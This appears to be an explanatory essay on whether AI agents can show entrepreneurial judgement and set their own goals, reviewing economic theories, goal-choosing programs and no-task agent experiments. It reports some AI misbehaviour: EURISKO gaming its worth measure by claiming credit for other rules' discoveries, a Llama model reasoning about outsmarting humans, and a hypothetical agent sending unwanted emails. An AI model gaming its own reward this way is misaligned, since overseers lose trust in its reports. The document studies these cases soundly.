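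Suppose the owner considers a breakfast spread made from used coffee grounds, which would cost 20,000 dollars to develop. A spreadsheet can calculate an expected value for this too. If success would bring in 150,000 dollars and has a 20 per cent chance, the expected profit is 0.2 × 150,000 − 20,000 = 10,000 dollars. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 5,000 dollars. The owner can expect a profit only if the chance is above about 13 per cent, and nobody has a record of coffee-ground spreads from which to estimate it. The list of outcomes is also incomplete. Customers might buy the spread as a skin scrub, a food inspector might ban it, or a supermarket might copy it within a month. The owner could add a row for "something else", but would have to guess its amount and probability.

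Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer does some sums, but the case is too unusual to work out the odds from similar cases. The manufacturer therefore makes an estimate, then a second estimate of how far to trust the first. Economists in this tradition use "entrepreneurial judgement" to mean acting on such estimates with money at stake. Knight thought this kind of uncertainty was the source of profit and of enterprise.

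The boundary between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than later writers often make it. Knight wrote that there are "all gradations" between a group of nearly identical cases and a unique decision, and that some basis for comparison probably always exists. Someone could count how many factory extensions had succeeded, though Knight doubted that a manufacturer would rely on the answer. An AI model trained on accounts of thousands of product launches may find a closer comparison for the spread than the owner could, which would bring some, but not all, of the owner's uncertainty nearer to risk.

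Knight also didn't think that good judgement had to come with reasons. He observed that people rarely know how they reach practical decisions, and that after some rambling thought they find they have made up their minds. He did suspect that the mind isn't mechanical, partly because it makes mistakes and machines generally don't. Language models undermine that argument because they make mistakes too, and Knight had warned against drawing conclusions from the crude machines of his day.

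### Noticing an opening and making a new one

In *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973), Israel Kirzner, a British-born American economist, described the entrepreneur as, above all, someone alert to opportunities that others have overlooked. Suppose a roaster sells surplus bags of coffee for 6 dollars while an office across town pays 9 dollars for the same coffee. Whoever notices can keep up to 3 dollars a bag, less the cost of delivery. Kirzner's pure entrepreneur needs no money of their own to do this if somebody will lend it.

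Kirzner distinguished alertness from searching. A shop owner who compares roasters' prices knows what information is missing and can decide how many phone calls it is worth. Alertness concerns things that people don't know they are missing. The agent that noticed forty customers buying a bag every two weeks seems alert in this sense, since nobody had told it to look for them. It can also read every sales record every night, which would not be worth an owner's time. But it can notice only what is in the information it receives. If parents stand in the cold outside the school opposite every afternoon, the owner may think of selling them hot drinks, but the agent can't see them. An agent that misses such an opportunity may lack the relevant facts rather than alertness.

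The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911) that entrepreneurs change the economy by carrying out "new combinations", rather than just finding openings in it. He listed five kinds: a new product, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organisation of an industry. The parts may all be old, so learning from existing text doesn't disqualify a language model. But the combination itself must be new, so a fourth café on a street with three would not count, and the subscription service would be a doubtful case.

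Having the idea isn't enough either. Schumpeter separated the inventor from the entrepreneur, who has to put the idea into practice while lenders, suppliers and customers would rather carry on as before. An agent could therefore write excellent business plans and still fail his test. But Schumpeter didn't require entrepreneurs to risk their own money, since whoever finances the venture bears that risk. By *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he even thought innovation was becoming routine work for teams of trained specialists. If he was right, the entrepreneur's job was already becoming easier to hand to a machine.

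### Owning what is at stake

Someone has to pay when a venture fails. Knight thought that uncertainty divides people into those who accept a fixed income and those who guarantee it. The entrepreneur promises wages, rent and payment for supplies, and keeps whatever is left. If the coffee shop owes 9,000 dollars a month and takes in 10,000, the owner keeps 1,000. If revenue falls to 8,500, the owner still pays the staff and the roaster in full and loses 500. Knight argued that the person who takes on this responsibility also controls the business, because hardly anyone would guarantee the results of another person's work without the power to direct it.

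An owner who lets an agent act freely comes close to separating control from liability, because the agent makes the decisions while the owner remains liable to the roaster. Knight might reply that the owner still has control, having chosen the agent and being able to switch it off, but Wiener's warning about fast machines applies here too.

Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein developed the ownership side of Knight's theory, notably in *Organizing Entrepreneurial Judgment* (2012). They argue that entrepreneurs can't simply sell their judgement. A person who believes in the coffee-ground spread usually can't prove its worth to a buyer beforehand, and no contract can cover every surprise. To act on the belief, the person needs control of assets such as a kitchen, equipment and money. Owning them also lets the person try new uses without asking permission each time.

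In related work with Kirsten Foss, they distinguish the owner's "original" judgement from the "derived" judgement of employees who use discretion the owner has given them. The second description fits the agent well, because although it may choose the project, the supplier and the price, the owner decides how much to entrust to it and can take the money back. On this account, even an agent with very good ideas is at most an enterprising employee.

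Whether a program can own the assets it puts at risk is mostly a question of law. A program generally can't own property or owe a debt, but a company, which isn't human either, can hold property and go bankrupt. If a legislature gave an agent the same status, the agent could become an owner without any change to its code or skill. One agent is said to have filled in the forms to register a company, which would show that it can do clerical work but not who owns the shares or is liable for the debts.

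An agent can start a venture, or do damage with one, without legally owning anything, but ownership may still affect its ability to run one. An owner who keeps judging badly eventually runs out of money and has to stop, while an agent spending someone else's money may continue until the owner notices. An experiment could measure whether having nothing at stake makes the agent careless.

### Can a machine supply the judgement?

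The present dispute is mainly about Knight's kind of uncertainty. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, accept that AI gives new ventures real advantages in prediction, but divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems that they think limit its use. In the coffee-ground spread example, "actor ignorance" covers things the owner doesn't know, such as whether people can stand the taste. "Practical indeterminism" means that the future isn't yet settled enough to be predicted from the present. "Agentic novelty" arises because people do new things, so a chef may invent a dish that makes the spread fashionable. "Competitive recursion" means that the shop and its rivals respond to each other, and each tries to allow for what the other will do.

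Townsend and colleagues conclude that parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, meaning roughly that no calculation can reach the answer faster than the events unfold. If so, this is a serious limit, but it applies to people too. The owner can't compute the future of the spread either. Showing that a person can be an entrepreneur but a machine can't also requires explaining what people do instead of computing it.

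In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI predicts from data, while people can form a causal theory of how something new might work and then run experiments to produce new data. They call the gap between what the data support and what someone believes a "data–belief asymmetry", and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1900 the record of powered flight consisted of failures, and a forecaster relying on it would have predicted that the next attempt would fail. The Wright brothers came to doubt the published figures for lift, so in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. They made their first powered flight in 1903.

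The example shows why a theory can be more useful than a forecast. It is weaker evidence that people are reliably good at forming such theories, because inventors of perpetual-motion machines also believed things that the data didn't support. Most beliefs of that kind are wrong, and the argument holds only if people are better than machines at picking the few that are right. An agent can also collect new data, for example by offering twenty jars of the spread at different prices and checking the results a week later. Felin and Holweg could reply that somebody still has to think of the right test, and that a system trained on what people have usually said will tend to suggest the usual tests. That worry is reasonable, and an experiment can test whether it is correct.

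Felin has since put the case more strongly in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a collection of essays by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026). He argues that AI is backward-looking by construction and only recombines past patterns. Another contributor, Felipe Csaszar, instead thinks the decisive question is whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn which present actions lead to better results.

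The journal's introduction to the same debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), leaves open which of these will matter more. It leaves building entirely new causal models to people for now, but notes that machines have often overtaken people without reasoning as they do. Companies handed trading decisions to algorithms once they could measure that the algorithms did better. The essay therefore predicts that AI will take over strategic decisions first where people can score the results, limit the losses, state the objective and say who is responsible. Even a capable agent could be kept from making a decision if it is unclear who would be liable.

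The evidence the essay reviews is mixed and mostly concerns narrower tasks. Kumar and colleagues studied how stock markets react to company acquisitions and found that models trained on historical data can predict better than human decision makers. This is consistent with Knight's view, since it is a prediction problem with many past cases. Kanis and colleagues gave people a language model while they worked on a strategic problem. The participants considered more aspects of the problem but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. However, people still made the decisions, so the experiment tested the model as an adviser and provides little evidence about how an agent would perform alone.

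Klein, the co-author of the ownership theory, still holds that AI can greatly improve analysis but can't replace human judgement under uncertainty, according to Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026). Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, also keep the person as decision maker, but they give AI a larger role. They think it can scan the surroundings for matters that need attention, help formulate the problem and suggest creative alternatives. Licklider and the early designers of decision support mostly left those jobs to people.

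Those who disagree with Townsend's group are making stronger claims. Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) replied with a commentary entitled *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) goes further. It argues that the claim that AI can't show entrepreneurial judgement, if stated so that evidence could refute it, is already "in the process of being falsified". The title alludes to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. Similarly, defining judgement as whatever machines can't yet do makes the claim impossible to test.

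That complaint is fair, but the paper also links judgement to the economist George Stigler's theory of search, in which a buyer keeps looking until another enquiry would cost more than it is likely to save. Kirzner would object that this theory covers only cases where people know what they are looking for. A machine that searches very well might still miss an opportunity that nobody thought to include in the search.

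Knight suggested a more practical way to settle such arguments. Nobody can calculate the odds of a unique decision, but people can look at how the same person's decisions have turned out across many different situations. He thought they constantly do this when choosing whom to put in charge. They could test an agent the same way, and more cheaply, by giving copies of it many different ventures. He added that such a judgment holds only within a more or less defined field, so an agent's success in selling coffee would be little evidence about whether it should open a bank.

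### Where a funded agent should fail

Knight, Kirzner and Schumpeter did not write about AI agents, so any prediction drawn from their theories is an inference. The table lists the most natural predictions for an agent that has money and the freedom to act as it chooses.

| Account of enterprise | Where the agent should fail | Ability or legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight: judgement under uncertainty | Large, unusual commitments, and knowing how far to trust its own estimates. It should cope with restocking and routine pricing. | Ability |
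| Kirzner: alertness | Noticing openings that nobody told it to look for | Ability |
| Schumpeter: new combinations | Starting anything except variants of existing businesses, and winning over reluctant lenders, suppliers and customers | Ability |
| Foss and Klein: judgement through ownership | Holding the assets and bearing the loss. Final authority should stay with a human or company owner. | Mainly legal position |
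| Townsend and colleagues: four problems of uncertainty | Coping when customers change their habits and rivals respond, so that it does worse in a live market than in a fixed simulation | Ability |
| Felin and Holweg: causal theory | Backing a sound idea that past data count against, and designing the test that would settle it | Ability |

An agent may also fail for reasons these theories don't cover. If it forgets that it has already ordered the milk, or gives a discount to everyone who asks, it has failed at shopkeeping before facing any real uncertainty. Success may also come from luck. If each of five unskilled agents has a one in five chance of making money by luck alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Anyone who hears only about the successful one will overestimate the agents' skill.

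Many human founders don't meet the standard these theories set. Most people who open coffee shops fail Schumpeter's test, as does an agent that opens an ordinary one. A fair trial would therefore compare the agent with people who have the same money, information and time.

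## Programs written to choose their own goals

For about fifty years, researchers have been building programs that choose their own goals. One working example is enough to refute the claim that no program can. The researchers' descriptions of how these programs choose let readers separate what each program decided from what its programmers had already decided for it.

### AM and its list of things to try

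In his Stanford University doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics without a problem to solve. He had looked for a scientific field whose activities had no specific goal. He gave the program 115 simple concepts, such as equality and the union of two sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. One rule was that if very few things satisfy a condition, a slightly looser one might be more interesting.

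AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with one or more reasons for doing it. It did the task with the highest priority, added any new tasks that came up along the way, and went back to the list. One formula set the priority:

priority = (√(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R is the rating of one reason. A is the worth of the type of action, C is the worth of the concept, and F is the worth of the aspect of the concept that the task deals with. All of these run from 0 to 1000, and the first bracket can't exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the task of checking examples of prime numbers has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, so the first bracket is √420,000 / 1000, or 0.648. Checking is worth 100, examples are worth 700 and primes are worth 800, so the second bracket is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. Multiplying the two brackets gives a priority of about 408. The priority also determined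 how long AM would work on the task, here roughly 41 seconds of computing time.

AM progressed from numbers through multiplication and factors to prime numbers without being told to look for them. It also conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. A user could interrupt AM and steer it towards another topic, but all the discoveries Lenat reported came from runs without guidance. Entirely on its own, AM found no mathematics that was new to the world. Lenat counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

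AM's choices depended heavily on what Lenat had put in. He wrote by hand every formula it used to rate a reason, and AM couldn't write new ones. AM still worked, though noticeably worse, when he gave every concept the same starting worth. But when he removed the concept of equality, it never discovered numbers. Lenat remarked that without its rules of thumb AM "would just sit there", because it would have nothing plausible to do.

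### How much of AM's success was Lenat's

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM*, an article with the same short title as the thesis, that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Haase (1987), who had rebuilt part of AM at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more specific in *Discovery Systems*, looking closely at how the program had discovered numbers.

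AM started with a test for whether two lists were equal and loosened it to check only whether they had the same length. It then used another rule to find a standard form that would make all lists of the same length identical, which it did by replacing every item with the letter T. A list of three apples and a list of three shoes both became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Haase objected that the program had only found a special kind of list, and that Lenat had supplied the rest of the meaning with the name.

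That objection seems a little harsh, because AM went on to define addition and multiplication on these lists, and they behaved as numbers should. Haase's other, more damaging finding is that the rule that produced the lists worked only once, because it couldn't do anything with its own results. That makes the rule look rather like a step that somebody already had in mind.

Lenat came to doubt AM's success for a different reason. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, for instance by replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gives another sensible definition. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that, seen this way, AM's success looks "much more like a fluke". Once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, the same changes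 rarely produced anything useful. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure despite its successful behaviour, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

All this is much stronger evidence against AM's ability as a mathematician than against the claim that it selected its own tasks. A program can choose its own tasks and still choose badly, or choose well only because someone gave it a subject in which discoveries are easy to make.

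Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also alter its own rules of thumb, including some for deciding what was worth pursuing. It designed fleets for a science-fiction war game. During practice battles, it lowered the value it assigned to energy guns because ships that carried them kept losing. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for himself.

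Lenat wrote that EURISKO "always has the initiative" and that its user "can request but never demand". The program put a user's request on its task list with a very high priority, but another task could still come first. Few assistants today have that much control over what they do next. EURISKO could also revise its own rules, which caused trouble. One rule it had written reached nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. Whenever the program modified the code that controlled it, it introduced bugs.

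### Goals that begin with a surprise

AM had nothing to do except explore, but a ship or a rover usually has a job already and needs a new goal only when something unexpected happens. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes ARTUE, a program built to choose new goals in such cases, which works in four steps. Suppose a similar program is steering a supply ship towards a port.

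1. It detects a discrepancy between what it predicted and what it observes. The fuel gauge is 15 per cent lower than it should be.
2. It looks for an explanation. A headwind would also have slowed the ship, and the speed is normal, so a leak fits better.
3. It forms a goal that suits the explanation, which is to reach the nearest repair dock.
4. It ranks the new goal against the goals it already has. The repair comes out above the delivery, and the ship turns.

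Nobody ordered the repair, but if the ship has to be sound to make its delivery, the repair is only a subgoal, and choosing it is initiative in means. If the program instead detects people in the water and forms the goal of rescuing them, that goal doesn't serve the delivery and may ruin it. Although the goal would be new to the voyage, the program would form it only because someone had already written a rule that connects people in the water with rescue and gives rescue a high rank. ARTUE's developers supplied rules of this kind for the third and fourth steps.

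NASA has used a simpler kind of goal selection on Mars. Radio signals take minutes to get there, and scientists usually send the Curiosity rover its plans about once a day, so a rover that has just arrived somewhere new may have to wait to be told what to examine. The AEGIS software lets it choose a target in the meantime. The software takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks, and measures properties such as size, shape and brightness. It then ranks the rocks against a description that scientists have sent and aims a laser instrument at the best match. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reported that the software hit the kind of material the scientists wanted 93 per cent of the time, against an expected 24 per cent for aiming blind.

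AEGIS selected those particular rocks, in many cases before anyone had seen them. But scientists had specified what kind of rock it should look for, and it cannot switch to another kind.

### Choosing what to learn

Other researchers wanted a program that would find things to do without being told what to look for. Their main idea was intrinsic motivation, which rewards a program for something about its own learning instead of for finishing a job. A program rewarded for surprise may get stuck watching television static, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) instead rewarded the program for learning progress, measured as a fall in its prediction error.

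Suppose a robot has tried three activities and recorded how wrong its predictions were at the start and end of each. The numbers are invented.

| Activity | Error at the start | Error at the end | Learning progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching static | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Watching a wall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The robot chooses the ball because its error there fell by 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, fifteen times as much as for the static. A robot programmed to seek the largest error would have chosen the static, and one programmed to seek the smallest would have chosen the wall.

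The program soon stops choosing the ball. If the ball's error falls to 0.20 and then 0.195 over the next two rounds, progress drops to 0.05 and then 0.005. By then even the static scores slightly higher, at 0.01. Practical versions therefore average over many attempts and sometimes try something at random, which lets them find new activities.

Oudeyer and colleagues put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. Nobody told it which toy was for what. It began with random movements, then spent periods concentrating on one kind of activity, and ended up mostly biting the toy it could bite and hitting the one it could hit.

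Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) surveyed later work of this kind in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal", and reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. They define a goal as a description and a test of whether the agent has achieved it. An agent that generates its own goals needs both, since it can't learn from a goal it can't check. Their earlier program CURIOUS chose which kind of goal to practise by how much its success rate had changed, up or down, so it also went back to skills it was losing. Another, IMAGINE, recombined words from a partner's descriptions of what it had done to set itself goals the partner had never mentioned.

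Language models made it much easier to generate goals. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. The model proposed each task based on the player's surroundings, possessions and completed tasks. It then wrote code to do the task, checked whether the attempt had worked, and saved successful code for reuse. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier agents the researchers compared it with. When they replaced its choice of tasks with a random one, it found 93 per cent fewer items. But Voyager's prompt included a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible.

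A weaker model does less with the same freedom. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small language model set itself tasks and let it keep notes in files. Over several runs it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for spotting perfect squares, all common exercises in such models' training text. If the model did not record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. Nachkov and colleagues thought that training could improve this, since nobody had trained the model to come up with tasks.

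### Absolute Zero

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by giving it thousands of problems, which people have to collect, and rewarding correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that rewards a single model both for proposing problems and for solving them.

Every problem involves a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 turns an input of 3 into an output of 7. In one type of problem, the model is given the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it is given the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In the third, it is given some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also fits pairs it hasn't been shown. Ordinary software checks the answers by running the code, so no person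 has to mark them. It also rejects a proposed problem if the code fails to run, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs when run twice.

The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the share that succeed, *s*, sets the reward for having proposed it:

- If *s* is 0 or 1, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − *s*.

If the model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, *s* is 0.25 and the proposal earns 0.75. If it solves the problem in 7 of 8, the proposal earns only 0.125. A proposal earns nothing if the model always or never solves the problem.

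Zhao and colleagues explain this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the most to problems the model almost always fails. One success in 8 earns 0.875, while 4 in 8 earn 0.5. The formula also doesn't measure learning. If the model proposed a program that scrambles a number beyond recognition and returns the last digit, guessing would be right about one time in ten. The proposal would earn around 0.9, although there was almost nothing to learn from it. A reward based on learning progress would have given this problem a low score, as it does with static.

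The method worked well anyway. Training began with a single trivial program, which returned its input, and the model proposed every task after that. A coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised its average on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. The self-trained model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised only on code. Larger coding models gained more, with rises of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A model from another family, Llama, gained less, rising from 16.0 to 19.2, and did slightly better, at 20.5, when trained on problems that people had chosen.

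"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, without which they could hardly have proposed a sensible program.

While inventing a puzzle, the Llama version also wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues found this alarming and called it an "uh-oh moment". Nobody had asked the model to outsmart people, but the remark is weak evidence of an aim, since training rewarded the model for puzzles that are hard to solve, and setting and solving puzzles was all it could do.

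### Successors in 2026

Several groups have since extended the method. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) offers the most direct evidence that learning to choose problems helps. Its system, OPT-Zero, writes and solves optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way for a company to make its deliveries. It averaged 81.6 per cent across six sets of test problems, compared with 75.1 per cent when the researchers trained it only to solve problems, not to propose them.

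*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends self-set practice from short puzzles to tasks with many steps. The model first explores its environment, then turns what it did into a task whose parts software can check. In a simulated set of everyday apps, about 22 per cent of attempts earned no reward by the end of training with these partial checks, compared with about 39 per cent without them. The method beat two other forms of self-set practice in all three settings tested and did nearly as well as training on tasks written by people.

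Practice of this kind can also stop producing improvement. According to *SPADE* (2026), an earlier system named R-Zero stopped improving after a while, and a later one got past that point with help from a store of existing knowledge. In *CompassPlay* (2026), people changed the reward itself, and with it what counts as a good problem. The paper notes that 1 − *s* has become a common choice, and instead rewards a proposed problem for where it moves the solver.

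### People wrote the rule for choosing

People wrote the rules these programs use to judge goals, which partly supports the argument that a machine only carries out orders. Lenat wrote AM's formula, NASA's scientists described the rocks, and Zhao and colleagues decided that a problem is good if the model solves it only sometimes. But choosing a goal is different from choosing the standard for judging it. A teacher who tells pupils to write about whatever interests them has set a standard, and the pupils still choose the subjects.

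| Program | What it chose | Standard it used | Could it change the standard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AM | Its next task in mathematics | Lenat's formulas for priority and worth | It adjusted the worth of concepts, but not the formulas |
| EURISKO | Its tasks and new rules of thumb | The worth of ideas and rules | In part: it wrote some new rules for judging |
| ARTUE | A response to a surprise | Rules and priorities from its authors | No |
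| AEGIS | A rock | The scientists' description | No |
| Robot dog | An activity | Learning progress | No |
| Voyager | Its next task in the game | An instruction to discover diverse things | No |
| Absolute Zero | A coding problem | The model solves it sometimes, preferably rarely | No |

All seven programs chose among goals, and several also generated goals that no one had listed for them. On the scale used here, AEGIS shows initiative in means. AM, Voyager and Absolute Zero show something close to initiative in projects, though their projects are small and limited to mathematics, a game or a set of puzzles. None shows initiative in ends, because each pursued a broad aim that its makers had given it.

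EURISKO came closest to choosing its own standard, but it kept a new rule because the rule scored well on the measure of worth that Lenat had given it. The rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries exploited that measure without replacing it. To fully choose a new standard, a program would have to give up its old standard for reasons that didn't come from that standard. The robot dog can't reject learning as a goal, even though it can lose interest in a particular toy.

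It isn't clear that people can do this either. The baker's daughter didn't choose the causes of her wish, and someone who gives up a career in banking to teach is also judging by a standard they already had. But people have many standards, which can conflict, and they can use some to criticise others. Most of the programs in the table have only one standard, so they can't use another to criticise it.

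A standard written by someone else can still lead to results that no one wanted. Suppose a software company builds a reward for learning progress into the agent it sells to the coffee shop. The agent can't yet predict how customers respond to strange emails, but its predictions improve with every batch it sends, so it sends more. The company gave the agent the broad aim of learning, and the agent chose the project. The shop's owner only wanted to sell coffee, and didn't ask for the aim or the project.

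## Experiments with agents given no task or an unstated need

AM, Voyager and the other programs that chose their own goals did so by a standard their makers had given them. An agent built on a language model can run without one. Researchers can give it no task and record what it does. They can also give it a user who needs something but hasn't asked for it, and test whether it detects the need. The experiment with no task is closer to what people imagine when they ask whether a machine can start something by itself, but its results are harder to interpret because there is no right answer to compare them with.

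### Eighteen runs without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six of the most capable models of the time, running each one three times for ten cycles. In each cycle, the agent could reason, use its tools and write a final response, which became a private note to itself for the next cycle. The software then started that cycle immediately. The agent could also write, read, search and delete stored memories, and send messages to a human operator, who could answer but not start a conversation. The agent couldn't run code or affect anything outside the system except by writing to the operator.

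The instructions described the model as an agent that existed in cycles and was designed for "continuous exploration." They included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want," and required all activity, including the choice of what to explore, to come from the model.

Szeider sorted the runs into three groups. In seven runs the agents built projects over several cycles, in four they ran experiments on themselves, and in seven they philosophised about their own nature.

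| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

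In one self-experiment, Gemini tried to predict its own behaviour. It wrote that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability, but when the cycle began, it read its notes about itself instead. It recorded the prediction as false and planned to predict only the type of action next time. One Opus run began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. Opus applied the puzzle to itself and decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship.

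### From ants to an algorithm

Szeider describes one of o3's runs cycle by cycle. In the first two cycles, the agent set itself the goal of building a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as its subject. Ants leave a scent, pheromone, on the paths they take. Shorter paths collect more of it, which attracts more ants, while the scent on unused paths evaporates. Computer scientists have copied this in algorithms that look for short routes through a network.

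In cycles 3 to 5, while examining how these algorithms fail, o3 proposed adding a "negative pheromone" that would repel later ants from bad paths. It wrote detailed pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language, that divides a path's attraction by 1 + *n*^γ, where *n* is the amount of negative pheromone and γ sets how strongly it repels. For example, if a path has an attraction of 6 and γ is 1, the result is 6 / 1 = 6 with no negative pheromone. When *n* is 2, it falls to 6 / 3 = 2, so ants choose the path less often. The agent noted with approval that the 1 prevents division by zero.

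In cycles 6 and 7, it analysed a case with only two paths and derived conditions for the algorithm to settle down. It connected the idea to a known technique in reinforcement learning and concluded that negative pheromone could work as a soft shield against dangerous actions. In cycles 8 and 9, it planned a test in a simple grid world and wrote the program for it.

The agent couldn't run the program, so in cycle 10 it traced the steps by reasoning. It predicted that the shielded version would fail much less often than the ordinary one and found four bugs in its own code, including a possible division by zero. The run ended with a plan to fix them.

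Nobody tested whether the algorithm works, and although Szeider calls it novel, computer scientists had tried repellent pheromones years earlier. The run is still fairly good evidence of initiative. Nobody had mentioned ants to the agent, and it kept to its subject for ten cycles, with each step building on the last. On the scale used here, o3 showed initiative in projects but not in ends, because the instructions had told it to explore.

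### What else could explain the choices

The instructions required the agent to act, and the software would have restarted an agent that did nothing. The experiment therefore shows only which things a model starts when told to start something, and can't show that it would start anything without being told. The instructions also dealt more with the agent's own existence than with anything else, and its only tools were a memory and a way to write to a person, so it isn't very surprising that so many agents took themselves as their subject.

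The operator may have influenced some of the runs too. In the run with the failed prediction, Gemini asked about its purpose, and the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom". Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic. In the Opus run, the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator questioned a connection it had made to Gödel's theorems. Near the end, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent concluded that finitude creates meaning.

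The three models that wrote to the operator most often were also the three that never built a project. Conversation may have encouraged introspection, or introspective models may send more messages. Conversation is least likely to have influenced the o3 runs, because that model averaged less than one message per run.

Eighteen runs are also few, though chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between models. If the eighteen labels were randomly reassigned, three to each model, three or more models would get matching sets only about once in 80 tries. But three matching runs are weak evidence that any one model is consistent. A model that builds projects in only 60 per cent of its runs would still have about a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of building them in all three. Szeider also set the randomness of the models' replies low, which makes repeated runs more alike.

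Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design rather than self-awareness. Language models learn from a great deal of text about artificial minds that wonder what they are, which could explain why some agents turned to philosophy. Others may have built projects because developers further train the models to finish tasks.

The agents' own accounts don't help to separate these explanations. Gemini wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to consult its notes first. Szeider had all six models rate the eighteen run histories for signs of inner experience, from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). Some histories received scores from 1 to 9, depending on the rater. Grok gave its own histories an average of 1 and Sonnet's an average of 9.3, even though the set-up presented each history as the rater's own.

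Szeider reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. The lack of requests is mildly informative because any agent could have sent one to the operator, but the lack of attempts to continue is much less informative because the agents had no tools for doing so.

### Why the smaller model wrote calculators

Nachkov and colleagues saw much less variety from their model, which had only 4 billion parameters and kept setting itself beginners' programming exercises. It could run code and read and write files, so it had more tools than Szeider's agents. They attribute the repetition to three causes.

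The first is the prompt. The model explored the files around it only when the researchers' instructions encouraged it to, so its exploration was largely a result of their wording. Even then, it often got stuck reading the same files.

Memory was another cause, since the model often repeated tasks it hadn't recorded. Sometimes it saved a result, such as a working prime checker, but not the task itself. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged the model to record each task together with what it had done and the outcome. If a user asked for something more original, the next run improved, but the model didn't save the advice and soon produced its usual kinds of task again.

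The third cause is the model's training, which included many such exercises but probably no practice in coming up with tasks. A model that has to invent a task from nothing will tend to produce a typical one.

This account fits the observations, but Nachkov and colleagues describe their results as qualitative and did not test the causes separately. The memory explanation has the best support, because changing what the model saved changed what it did next. The same three causes could apply to o3, which chose a more interesting subject, though one found in many textbooks.

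### Controls that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order to choose | The same agent with permission to stop, and no order to be active | It stops early or does nothing |
| The rest of the wording | Several prompts with the same meaning, some without any mention of cycles or memory | The topics change with the wording |
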